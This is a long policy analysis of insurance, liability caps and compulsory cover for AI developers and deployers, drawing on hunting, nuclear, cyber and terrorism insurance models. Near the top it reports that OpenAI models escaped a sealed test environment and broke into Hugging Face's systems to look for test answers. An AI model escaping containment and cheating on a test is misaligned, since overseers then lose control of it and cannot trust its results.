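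Old policy wording can limit cover even without an exclusion. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. CSIS describes a review that drew on input from about 700 corporate security chiefs and advised them to check how their insurance policies define "user". If the word means only employees and contractors, the insurer may not have to pay for what a rogue agent does.

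In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of business policy and found that 90 of the 112 combinations were excluded. That count overstates the gap in cover, because a company needs only one policy that covers a given loss. An employment policy, for example, isn't expected to cover a patent dispute. Injury and property damage caused by defective AI, the two kinds of harm that hunters must insure against, were still insurable, but the comparison predates the January exclusions.

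### Policies written for AI

A small market for explicit AI cover has developed alongside the exclusions.

| Seller | What the policy covers | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system performing worse than agreed | Insurer and customer must agree on a measure, such as an error rate |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false output and breaches of regulations | $25 million per customer |
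| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Harm from AI agents | $50 million per customer, who must pass quarterly outside tests |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | The claim must arrive while the policy is running |
| AXA XL | Corrupted training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU AI Act | Only for companies' own generative models |
| CFC | AI losses, within seven existing products | Fairly small sums |

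Not all of these policies would satisfy an insurance condition. Munich Re's policy can pay a hospital whose program makes too many mistakes, but that is of little use to a patient unless the policy also covers her claim. A policy like Testudo's would not cover the claim of a patient who discovers her injury after the policy has ended, unless the insurer had agreed to accept late claims.

The sums are large enough for many deployers, since even $25 million is several times the €3 million of cover that German doctors must prove they have. But AXA XL does not cover companies that use somebody else's model, such as ChatGPT, as most deployers do. CSIS explains that an insurer can check a model more easily if its customer controls it. An insurance condition for hospitals would therefore fall mainly on organisations that insurers find hard to assess.

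Customers seem to want the cover. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, including Germany, over 90 per cent saw a need for it, and more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more to get it. Insurers hesitate partly because they cannot tell what an average claim costs. CSIS contrasts the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada lost over its chatbot's false statement with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. But the two cases have little in common besides AI, and an insurer of hospital triage programs would need to know about medical injuries instead.

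Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Cyber insurance started small and grew to $16.6 billion a year in the United States, and they expect explicit AI cover to grow in the same way. They may well be right, but CSIS notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. A lawmaker who wants an AI permit to start in 2028 needs to know what cover companies will be able to buy by then.

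### How frontier developers insure themselves

OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report that CSIS cites. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, from its own funds to settle a single claim.

Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. Google, Meta and Microsoft already use captives for some of their risks. A captive can buy reinsurance, but otherwise it pays claims with money from the company it insures. A rule worded like the Federal Hunting Act, which requires only that the insurer be based in the EU or have a German branch, might let a developer's captive issue the certificate.

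Developers also limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other developers offer similar terms. The cap does not bind an injured patient, who has no contract with OpenAI, but it could limit how much a hospital's insurer recovers from OpenAI after compensating her. If the hospital pays €200,000 a year for the model and the patient receives €3 million, the insurer could recover only €200,000. German courts often refuse to enforce such caps in standard terms, particularly for personal injury, but the German rules might not apply to a contract under another country's law. Lawmakers who license hospitals and rely on insurers to recover the cost from developers would need to restrict these caps.

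### When nobody will sell

If a permit requires insurance that no insurer will sell, nobody can get the permit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which draws on conversations with insurers, suggests that a few might sell a frontier developer hundreds of millions of dollars of cover. It predicts that the market will fail if the law requires much more than $500 million. A law that required $2 billion now would therefore, in effect, ban frontier development.

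Businesses have had to stop work before because they could not get insurance. In 2012, the United States and its European allies cut tankers carrying Iranian oil off from liability insurance. Most large oil ports require that insurance, so the tankers could not unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply, as the governments intended. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover on their own initiative, and major American building projects stopped because banks would not lend without it.

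Weil (2026) defends this effect in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. If a company has to slow down or change direction because it cannot afford the premium, he writes, "that is the system working". The premium puts a price on the harm the company may do to others, so a company that cannot earn enough to pay it is probably doing more harm than good.

This reasoning holds only if the premium is close to the expected harm, and for AI it may be far above it. The insurers behind the estimate above would charge about 6 to 10 per cent of the sum insured. At 8 per cent, a developer would pay $24 million a year for $300 million of cover. Nobody knows whether the yearly chance of a claim for the full sum is closer to 1 per cent or 8 per cent. If it is 1 per cent, the expected loss is only $3 million, and the other $21 million pays for uncertainty, capital, costs and profit. If it is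 8 per cent, the expected loss equals the premium.

An insurer may also refuse a careful company for reasons unrelated to its conduct. If the insurer already covers a thousand users of the same model, it might turn away the next because a single fault could affect them all. Insurers also have no reason to count benefits to other people. A triage program may save several lives for each patient it harms, but the hospital does not receive the value of those lives and cannot spend it on premiums. Society usually loses much less when a hunter cannot get insurance than when a hospital cannot get it for such a program.

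Insurers are also less accountable than a licensing authority. A hunter can challenge the authority's refusal in court, but an insurer generally need not justify turning a customer down. CSIS concedes that insurers are not democratically accountable and replies that legislation is often impossible to pass or obsolete by the time it is enacted. That explains why insurers end up setting standards, but it is a weak reason to let their refusal of cover prevent an operator from getting a licence.

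Insurers' refusal to cover an AI system deserves most weight when several of them have examined it and found the same fault, and little weight when they exclude all AI systems as a class. Lawmakers could allow for such blanket exclusions by applying the insurance requirement only once several unconnected insurers offer cover for the required sum, and by accepting bank guarantees or other financial security until then.

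### Four proposals to widen the market

None of CSIS's four proposals would require companies to buy insurance. The cheapest is an incident database at NIST, the American standards agency. Companies would report ordinary incidents voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots have reported near misses to NASA since 1976. Companies would have to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

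State insurance regulators would also form a working group with federal officials. The group would recommend how broad exclusions may be, identify which losses businesses cannot insure, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London imposed a similar duty for cyber risks from 2020. These declarations would show which policies could support an AI permit.

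The third proposal is a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers. CSIS would prepare it now but wait for better loss data before setting the amounts.

Finally, governments would license independent verification organisations, private bodies that test AI systems against published standards. Connecticut will license up to five in a pilot from July 2027, and courts there will give the organisations' findings a defined weight as evidence. The nonprofit Fathom developed the idea of such organisations and also paid for the CSIS paper.

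A bill in Ohio would go further than Connecticut and presume that the company behind a verified system is not liable for the risks the verifier checked. An injured person could rebut this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of deliberate misconduct, deception of the verifier or concealment of risks. That would work badly with compulsory insurance, because a hospital could have a valid policy for its triage program while a patient harmed by an ordinary mistake had almost no chance of a claim, and the insurer would owe her nothing.

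### Insurers in place of paid auditors

Weil objects that developers would choose and pay these verifiers, so strict verifiers would lose business to lenient ones. He compares them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which depended on fees from the issuers they rated. The state could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, but officials would need the expertise to recognise leniency. If they had it, there would be much less reason to use private verifiers.

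CSIS replies that rating agencies had no public supervisor, whereas verifiers would need a licence and their staff could not own shares in the companies they check. Those rules would prevent some conflicts of interest, but a developer could still switch to another verifier after a bad result.

Weil would make frontier developers buy liability insurance and let the insurers do the checking, because insurers have their own money at stake. A verifier that underestimates a risk still collects its fee, but an insurer that does so loses money. If a developer has a 2 per cent yearly chance of causing a $100 million loss, an insurer that estimates 1 per cent charges $1 million for a risk that costs it $2 million a year on average. An insurer that estimates 4 per cent charges $4 million and loses the customer to a competitor.

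Weil expects the insurer to keep monitoring the developer, because the insurer's money remains at risk until the policy ends. The insurer could hire the same specialists a verifier would use and make continued cover conditional on the developer fixing the problems they find. In the Hugging Face case, an insurer might have required a better barrier between the test and the internet before allowing further tests.

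Policies would normally cover the developer's whole business for a year, and the insurer could set a new price at each renewal. A major change, such as a new frontier training run or the publication of a model's weights, would trigger a fresh assessment at once. The existing policy would cover smaller updates.

Weil thinks insurers can start selling cover without a record of past losses, as they did with satellites and nuclear reactors. They could base premiums on computing power, safety tests and how widely a model is used, and charge more where the evidence is unclear. A developer could then lower its premium by giving the insurer more evidence. The state would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers are solvent, which needs no expertise in AI.

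The weakness is that an insurer may take a long time to discover a mistake. In the example, the insurer that charges half the right price has an 82 per cent chance of paying no claim for ten years. Until it has to pay one, it looks more successful than its careful competitors and may attract their customers. Weil says that insurers must bear the losses from underpricing, but the underwriter who set the price may have changed jobs before those losses occur.

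Weil accepts that premiums are a poor guide to the risk of tail losses. An insurer with $5 billion can lose no more than that, even if a catastrophe costs $500 billion, so it is itself judgment-proof and has no more reason than a paid auditor to look for such risks. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of extreme risks. He also expects some indirect protection, because better security and containment reduce both small and large losses.

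### What cyber insurers required and learned

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from data theft and attacks on computer systems, is the closest test so far of whether insurers can make a fast-changing technology safer. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to expand the market, hoping that insurers would find out which precautions worked and reward companies for taking them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, conclude that insurers largely failed to do this.

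Many insurers required encryption, firewalls and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), but they relied mainly on questionnaires to check for them. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication while some old accounts still needed only a password. Brokers and customers pressed for light checks, and a strict insurer risked losing business to a competitor.

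Most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. A firm that spent heavily on security could therefore pay the same as a careless firm of equal size. Such pricing is close to the flat premium in the earlier example.

Insurers also learned less from claims than officials had hoped. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff explain that the lawyers insurers supplied after an attack sometimes did not want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, because the record could help people suing the company. The same record could also have shown the insurer which safeguards worked.

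Gaps in insurers' data on cyberattacks became obvious in 2019 and 2020, when a wave of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised insurers. They doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. For years, American companies had to report thefts of personal data but not most other attacks, so insurers had no reliable count of those attacks. Congress did not pass a broader reporting law for critical infrastructure until 2022.

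Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with generative AI and agents. If an attacker uses AI to write malicious software, neither the victim nor the insurer may ever find out that AI was used. They are more hopeful about self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and frequent enough to count. For most AI systems, they would rather have governments require incident reports, audits and tests.

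Cyber insurers may deserve more credit than this. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* attributes the spread of multi-factor authentication partly to insurers' caution. Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) adds that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying only on yearly questionnaires. These improvements came about two decades after the first policies, so they also support Schwarcz and Wolff's warning against waiting for insurers.

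### When insurance makes companies safer

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm only if companies were taking too little care beforehand and insurers then improve safety more than moral hazard weakens it. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, though his analysis is less favourable to compulsory insurance than that might suggest. He finished the underlying research before joining, and the company did not fund it.

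#### Why AI developers may take too little care

The usual explanation is that companies are judgment-proof, but Trout finds this less important for the largest developers. He estimates that private insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay that themselves, but many start-ups could not. His company figures are from 2025 and already outdated, though growth since then mostly strengthens his point about the largest firms. Weil gives the problem more weight because he is considering losses greater than a developer's entire value.

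Trout considers competition a bigger problem. Developers compete for customers, and spending on new abilities may attract more of them than spending on safety. Safety research also helps rivals. Suppose a better way of containing agents costs $50 million to develop and would save each of five developers $20 million in damages. No single developer would save enough to cover the cost, but an insurer covering all five would save $100 million in claims and could fund the work itself.

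Developers also share a reputation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant damaged every American reactor operator, including the careful ones. A serious AI accident could do the same to AI developers, yet each would prefer that its competitors pay to prevent one. Finally, start-up founders tend to be overconfident, and the company that releases a dangerous system first may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

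These distortions are strongest for rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Trout sees much less for insurers to correct when frequent, small faults harm a developer's own customers.

#### When insurers take the trouble

According to Trout, insurers tend to inspect large companies with large policies, because one thorough inspection can prevent a very expensive claim. Specialist insurers do better at prevention than general insurers. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums to their findings. Insurers also invest more in prevention when they have few competitors, because fewer rivals can then use the results for free.

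The liability rule can also affect whether insurers try to prevent accidents. Under fault liability, an insurer may find it cheaper to hire good lawyers. Strict liability makes spending on lawyers less worthwhile, because careful record-keeping or a clever defence does not remove the duty to pay.

Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insured companies sometimes became less careful where pollution was frequent and minor, but insurance seems to have reduced harm from serious pollution such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks. In another study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30 per cent safer, but they had volunteered and were already safer than average.

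#### Two ways to write the duty

Trout describes a badly designed duty to insure and a better one. The hunting rule has more in common with the first.

| | Hunting rule | Trout's worse version | Trout's better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Over 400,000 hunters | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| Minimum sum | €500,000 for injuries | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
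| Harm covered | Hunting accidents | Many kinds, mostly small | Named catastrophes |
| Exclusions | Allowed if they do not defeat the purpose | Widely allowed | Not allowed for the named catastrophes |
| Accepted insurers | Any based in the EU or with a German branch | Almost any, including captives | Financially strong insurers, but no captives |

Under the worse version, Trout expects insurers to compete for customers, check little and wait to learn the risk from claims. The largest developers would use their captive insurers. He expects this to do little for safety, and a hunting-style rule for thousands of AI deployers would probably do little too.

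Such a rule could still get injured people paid. The version Trout prefers covers only catastrophes, so it would not help a patient harmed by a triage program. A lawmaker who wants both compensation for ordinary accidents and safer frontier models would need two rules. The rule for frontier models would require more cover than insurers now sell, so Trout would have developers insure one another or have the government make insurers share the risk.

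Trout accepts that insurers may struggle to price cover for individual AI systems, but thinks even crude prices can help. If the premium rises with the number of agents a developer runs, the developer has a reason to run fewer, though not to make each one safer. An insurer can also refuse cover to anyone who lacks a basic safeguard, without knowing exactly how much that safeguard reduces the risk.

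Trout's best example of pricing without much data is nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers put the chance of a serious accident at about one in 400 per reactor per year. A government study put it at one in 20,000, and the insurers proved much closer. But serious accidents are so rare that one good estimate is weak evidence that insurers are generally good at pricing with little data.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

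Much of the disagreement between Weil, Trout, and Schwarcz and Wolff is about facts that insurers and regulators could establish, but better data cannot settle whether private companies should decide who may operate high-risk AI systems.

One question is whether past losses can predict future ones. Insurers would need to know how much each kind of system was used, what went wrong and what it cost. A count of incidents is not enough, since it may rise only because more people use AI. Illinois's new law requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but those reports may never include a patient's injury at an ordinary hospital. Regulators could ask insurers to record their expected claims before each year begins and then compare them with the actual claims. If the forecasts improved over several years, there would be less reason to share Schwarcz and Wolff's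 doubts about pricing.

How much insurers can learn about the models also matters. CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found in June that insurers could not properly evaluate frontier models. Developers restrict access to some of the most capable models, and many public tests have become too easy to show differences between models. Weil proposes charging secretive developers higher premiums, but this would encourage openness only if the extra premium exceeded what developers would lose by being more open.

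To test whether insurers charge careful companies less, a regulator could request quotes for pairs of companies with the same revenue and industry but different safeguards. If the quotes hardly differed, AI insurers would be repeating the mistakes of cyber insurers. If they did differ, the regulator could then check whether the companies with lower premiums had fewer accidents. AIUC's quarterly tests could provide early evidence, but careful companies may be more willing to take them, so a simple comparison with other companies would overstate the tests' benefit.

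Regulators could also measure how quickly a system's test results go out of date by checking how well they predict its failures one month, six months and a year later. If the results become useless within three months, annual repricing is too slow, and Weil's proposal depends on insurers noticing major changes between renewals. If they remain informative for a year, Schwarcz and Wolff's argument that the data go out of date too quickly is much weaker.

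Whether compulsory insurance prevents accidents is the hardest of these facts to establish. One of the pollution studies Trout cites, by Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), shows how to do it. They examined underground fuel tanks in American states over 14 years. One state stopped paying for clean-ups from a public fund and left tank owners to buy private insurance, whose price depended on the condition of the tanks. Leaks fell by more than 20 per cent. Lawmakers could allow a similar comparison by introducing an insurance condition for hospital AI in some regions a few years before others, while keeping the safety rules the same everywhere.

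## Losses larger than any insurer can pay

Even the worst hunting accidents rarely cause more harm than a hunter can insure against. A €1 million minimum would have covered all €800,000 of the hiker's harm, and some insurers sell hunters €50 million of cover. If the German minimum is too low, Parliament can raise it and hunters can buy the extra cover.

An AI catastrophe could cost hundreds of times more than private insurers can pay. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Weil thinks a catastrophe involving AI could cost as much or more. Trout estimates that insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, roughly one eight-hundredth of the COVID-19 figure.

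The insurable layer consists of the losses that private insurers can price and pay. Tail losses are the very rare, very large losses above that layer, and someone other than an insurer has to bear them.

### Why a higher minimum does not help

If a law required every frontier developer to insure for $16 trillion before getting a permit, no sound insurer would sell the policy and developers could not get permits. The world's reinsurers together hold less than a trillion dollars of capital, and they need it for hurricanes, earthquakes and everything else they cover.

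An unsound insurer might sell such cover, which would be worse. With $5 billion of capital, it could pay victims about 31 cents per $1,000 of losses. The developer's insurance certificate would satisfy the licensing authority but be almost worthless after a catastrophe.

Insurers could cover only part of a loss this large, and someone else would have to bear the rest. Insuring more developers would not help much, because there are only a few of them and their losses may be correlated.

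Insurers also misjudge disasters they have not imagined. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares how insurers fared in the COVID-19 pandemic. Life insurers, whose models included pandemics, coped fairly well. Business interruption insurers took heavy losses, partly because they had not foreseen long lockdowns and partly because courts read their exclusions narrowly.

### How American nuclear law divides the loss

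Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s. American utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers had no accident record to base premiums on. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which divides the cost of an accident into layers.

The first layer is private insurance of $500 million for each reactor site. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a site with one reactor paid an average of about $1.1 million for this cover in 2025. That is 0.2 per cent of the sum insured. At the 6 to 10 per cent that insurers might charge a frontier developer, the same cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year. The $500 million is a lifetime total for the site, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* page, so each claim reduces what is left for the next.

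If an accident costs more than $500 million, the operators of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, wherever it happened. They owe up to $158 million per reactor, plus a possible surcharge of 5 per cent. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total, including the first $500 million, at about $16.3 billion, which is also the cap on the industry's liability. But an operator pays at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the operators' full share could take more than six years, and some victims would have to wait.

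For losses above the cap, the Act commits Congress only to considering further relief and does not specify where the money would come from. Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer of the scheme, which makes its support sound firmer than it is. Victims have a right to compensation only from the first two layers.

No American nuclear accident has exhausted the first layer of insurance. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They paid about $71 million in all, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would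 be limited to $47.8 billion, about half that amount.

Nuclear operators face an insurance condition much like the hunter's, although they may also use their own resources or another approved form of security. Under *Title 10* of the Code of Federal Regulations, an insured operator files the policy and a certificate from the insurer, and the Commission records its approval in the licence. At least 30 days before a policy ends, the operator must show that it has renewed the policy or has other cover, whereas a German hunting authority may learn of a lapse only afterwards. If the cover is inadequate, the Commission may suspend or revoke the licence, but it does not have to.

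To secure the second layer, the Commission also requires each operator to show every year that it could pay its share of another operator's accident, for example with a letter of credit or proof of sufficient cash flow. If an operator still fails to pay, the Commission can pay on its behalf and recover the money from the operator's property.

### Unlimited liability in Germany

Germany closed its last power reactors in April 2023, but the Atomic Energy Act still applies to research reactors, fuel factories and stored waste. Its liability rules, sections 25 to 40c in Lexmea's *Atomgesetz*, make the operator of a nuclear installation strictly liable and exempt everyone else. A farmer with contaminated fields cannot sue the company that supplied a faulty pump, but also does not need to discover that the pump was faulty. Because only the operator is liable, one set of insurers covers the liability.

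German law does not cap nuclear operators' liability, except for accidents caused by war and similar events. It does cap the financial security they must hold, at €2.5 billion. While the power reactors were running, insurers provided about €256 million of this, and the operators' parent companies promised to cover the rest for one another.

The state could have covered that upper part. A 1990s bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes*, would have raised the maximum security from 500 million to five billion marks, with the federal government providing whatever operators could not obtain from insurers. Five billion marks is almost exactly the present €2.5 billion, but the industry ended up guaranteeing most of that sum for the power reactors.

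Security is also a condition of the licence. The authority may not grant a licence without it, and must revoke the licence if the operator does not restore missing security by a deadline.

The state indemnifies operators only for harm that their financial security doesn't cover, and only until the security and the indemnity together reach €2.5 billion. If a research reactor with €100 million of security caused €1 billion of harm, the state would pay the other €900 million. If a plant's security had already paid out €2.5 billion, the state would pay nothing. The state can reclaim its payments from an operator who was grossly careless.

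For damage above €2.5 billion, the operator is liable with all its assets. If it could raise €20 billion in total, more than three quarters of the damage from a €90 billion disaster would still go unpaid. Germans may also depend on other countries' liability rules, since fallout crosses borders. In *Nukleare Haftungs- und Deckungsvorsorge*, Reuster (2017) found that the expected cost of a nuclear accident was at least 100 to 1,000 times the liability limits and security of reactor operators in neighbouring countries. Greenpeace Energy, an electricity supplier opposed to nuclear power, commissioned the study, and estimates for the worst accidents vary widely. But the damage at Fukushima was more than 30 times the security Germany requires.

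### Trout's nuclear model for AI

In 2024, Trout proposed capped strict liability and compulsory insurance for frontier AI developers, following the American nuclear rules. Only the developer would be liable. The regime would apply to what he calls "Critical AI Occurrences", which lawmakers could define by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the threat involved (such as a biological weapon) or what was harmed (such as a power grid).

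If a frontier model caused such a disaster through a hospital's computers, the hospital would owe the victims nothing and so would not need catastrophe cover. Insurers could then put all the money they were willing to risk into covering a few developers instead of spreading it over thousands of overlapping policies.

Trout defends the cap mainly by arguing that liability is already limited in practice, because a developer cannot pay more than it owns. If lawmakers set the legal cap well above a developer's assets and required insurance, victims could receive more than they would from a bankrupt company. He also argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and he doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful. He thinks they would mainly do less, and society would lose some of the benefits of AI.

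Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its liability cap an unjustified subsidy, because nuclear companies do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get an assured source of money, possibly sooner than through ordinary lawsuits.

Both sides can be right about AI, depending on what they compare a liability cap with. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and a one in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. Under a $200 billion cap, the developer and its insurer would bear $200 million of that expected harm, and other people would bear $800 million. Without a cap or insurance, the developer would bear only $50 million, because it would go bankrupt after paying out its $50 billion.

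The calculation assumes that somebody sells $200 billion of cover, which nobody does. A cap at that level would also protect shareholders of the largest companies, such as Alphabet, from losses they could have paid, because these companies are worth far more than $200 billion.

Germany's nuclear law and hunting law both limit the compulsory cover and leave the liability unlimited. An AI statute could do the same. The insurer would know the most it could owe, and a rich developer would still owe anything above that amount. Trout's point about premiums is therefore a good reason to limit the cover but a weaker one to limit the developer's liability.

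### Other ways to pay for tail losses

The main alternatives to ordinary insurance put the loss on different people.

| Tool | Who bears the loss | Money available |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | Perhaps $350–500 million at first |
| Mutual insurer | The developers that own it | Depends on its reserves and members |
| Shared liability | The other frontier developers | $50 billion in the example below |
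| State backstop | Insurers, then taxpayers and future policyholders | Up to $100 billion a year for terrorism |
| Punitive damages after a near miss | The developer, before any catastrophe | None for the victims of a later catastrophe |

#### Catastrophe bonds

Buyers of a catastrophe bond earn a high return but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Reti and Weil (2026) propose catastrophe bonds for frontier AI.

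Investors in a catastrophe bond would pay, say, $400 million into a company set up to hold the money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors every year, much as it would pay an insurance premium. If a catastrophe met the conditions in the bond, the company would release the money to compensate victims. Otherwise the investors would get it back when the bond ended. Because the money would be there from the start, victims would not have to rely on an insurer staying solvent.

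Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2 per cent a year and add four to six times as much for the uncertainty. A developer would then pay 10 to 14 per cent of the insured sum each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million, about as much as the private insurance for one American nuclear site. They think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but $5 billion is only 0.03 per cent of $16 trillion.

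The conditions for payment are difficult to write. A bond that pays only after a court judgment leaves victims waiting. A bond can pay sooner if the trigger is, for example, an AI system gaining access to a certain amount of resources, but it may then pay when nobody is hurt or fail to pay when many people are. Reti and Weil suggest setting the money aside as soon as a measurable failure occurs and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

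Investors might also demand a higher return because a serious AI accident would probably push down technology shares at the same time as they lost money on the bonds. Under the proposal, developers with weaker safety practices, as measured by an independent index, would pay more, and regulators could make a minimum amount of bonds a condition of a licence. An authority could check this condition easily because the money is already in an account.

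If nobody bought the bonds, Reti and Weil would take this as a sign that the danger might be greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might have stayed away only because they could not judge the danger, like insurers that exclude every kind of AI.

#### A mutual insurer

A mutual is an insurance company owned by its customers. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, proposes one for frontier developers. The mutual would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. Trout works for AIUC, and The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) names Kvist and Dattani among AIUC's founders.

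Members of a mutual insurer pay for each other's accidents, so they have a reason to check on each other. American nuclear operators own a mutual that insures damage to their plants, and its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects reactors. Trout (2024) describes a case in which a utility ignored warnings. The institute passed them to the company's board and the government regulator, which led to the chief executive's dismissal.

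Developers might not form a mutual on their own. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests threatening them with a pool that the government would make insurers form, because the pool's cover would probably cost developers much more. A mutual would return its surplus to its members and could borrow engineers from them.

A mutual with five members would have problems that a large one would not. Its members, who are rivals, might agree on weak standards, or on standards that newcomers could not afford to meet. If one member caused a catastrophe, governments might shut down the other members' models just when the mutual needed those members' money.

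#### Five developers and a shared bill

*Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman 2025) proposes that when a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers should have to pay the rest. The scheme resembles the second layer of cover under the Price-Anderson Act and does not require an insurer.

If five developers each owed $10 billion after any catastrophe, whoever caused it, together they would provide $50 billion. That is two and a half times Trout's estimate of the most that private insurers could cover for one company, and more than the $32.5 billion that insurers lost in the attacks of 11 September 2001. But it is about 0.3 per cent of the $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States. In a catastrophe that costly, a person who had lost $100,000 would receive about $310. To pay everyone in full, each developer would have to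 owe $3.2 trillion.

The American nuclear industry shares its losses among 95 reactors and can raise $15 billion by collecting at most $158 million for each, before the surcharge. Five AI developers paying the same amount would raise only $790 million. In the example, each developer owes 63 times as much as the operator of one reactor. If German hunters shared a €1 million shortfall equally, each would pay about €2.30.

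A small group also loses a larger share of its money when a member cannot pay. The nuclear scheme loses about 1 per cent of its second layer if the operator of one reactor fails to pay, but the total from the five developers would fall by 20 per cent if one of them failed to pay. The developer that caused the catastrophe is the most likely to be bankrupt, which would leave $40 billion. Lawmakers would therefore need to require something like the yearly proof of funds that American reactor operators provide.

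Friedman would divide the bill among developers in proportion to their risk, which the authority would estimate from figures such as computing power and AI revenue. A developer with 40 per cent of the measured risk would owe $20 billion of the $50 billion. Computing power and revenue are easy to check, but they are poor measures of how careful a developer is.

Friedman's stronger argument is that developers would watch each other. If one of the five had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, each of the others would pay an average of $100 million a year for its accidents. A safety method that halved the chance would save each of them $50 million a year, so a developer that found one would have a reason to share it with a rival.

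#### A state backstop

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 to bring back the terrorism cover that insurers had withdrawn after 11 September 2001. Before the attacks, insurers had usually included it in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, the price per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

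The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act requires certain insurers to offer terrorism cover, and the federal government shares the largest losses. After a large enough attack, an insurer first pays a deductible of 20 per cent of its yearly premiums for the types of insurance involved. The government then pays 80 per cent of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in such premiums and $1.2 billion in claims would pay $400 million, and the government $800 million. If total losses stay below a threshold set by law, the government must recover much or all of its money through surcharges on later premiums.

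The terrorism scheme covers at most $100 billion of losses a year. Weil points out that Congress could choose a different figure for AI. That figure would need to be much higher, since even a terrorist attack could exceed the current cap. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) cite a modelled attack on nuclear power plants that would cost more than $240 billion.

The Treasury also asks insurers every year to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI catastrophes and put spending on the terrorism programme at only $4 million to $7 million a year. They accept that an AI catastrophe could be far larger and harder to predict, but argue that estimates can be useful without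 being precise. Lawmakers would at least learn which losses nobody had arranged to pay.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) objects that state-funded compensation makes it easier for developers to keep the profits from AI while the public pays for its disasters. It also warns that such funding could encourage countries to compete by weakening their AI rules. It notes that few scholars want the state to cover all losses unless the government is closely involved in the risky activity or benefits from it.

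But governments often help after a disaster whether or not they have promised to. Trout and colleagues argue that a promise made in advance lets the state ask for something in return, such as better security, more openness or a fee. They add that the American nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest net income. That income is weak evidence that the fees are high enough, because no accident has yet reached the upper layers. Trout's companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes charging developers for risks that no insurer can cover and using the money for research to reduce them.

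#### Punitive damages after a near miss

Punitive damages are money that a court orders a defendant to pay on top of compensation for the harm it caused. Weil wants courts to award them when a developer's conduct did limited harm but could easily have led to a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the risk of catastrophe while it still had the money.

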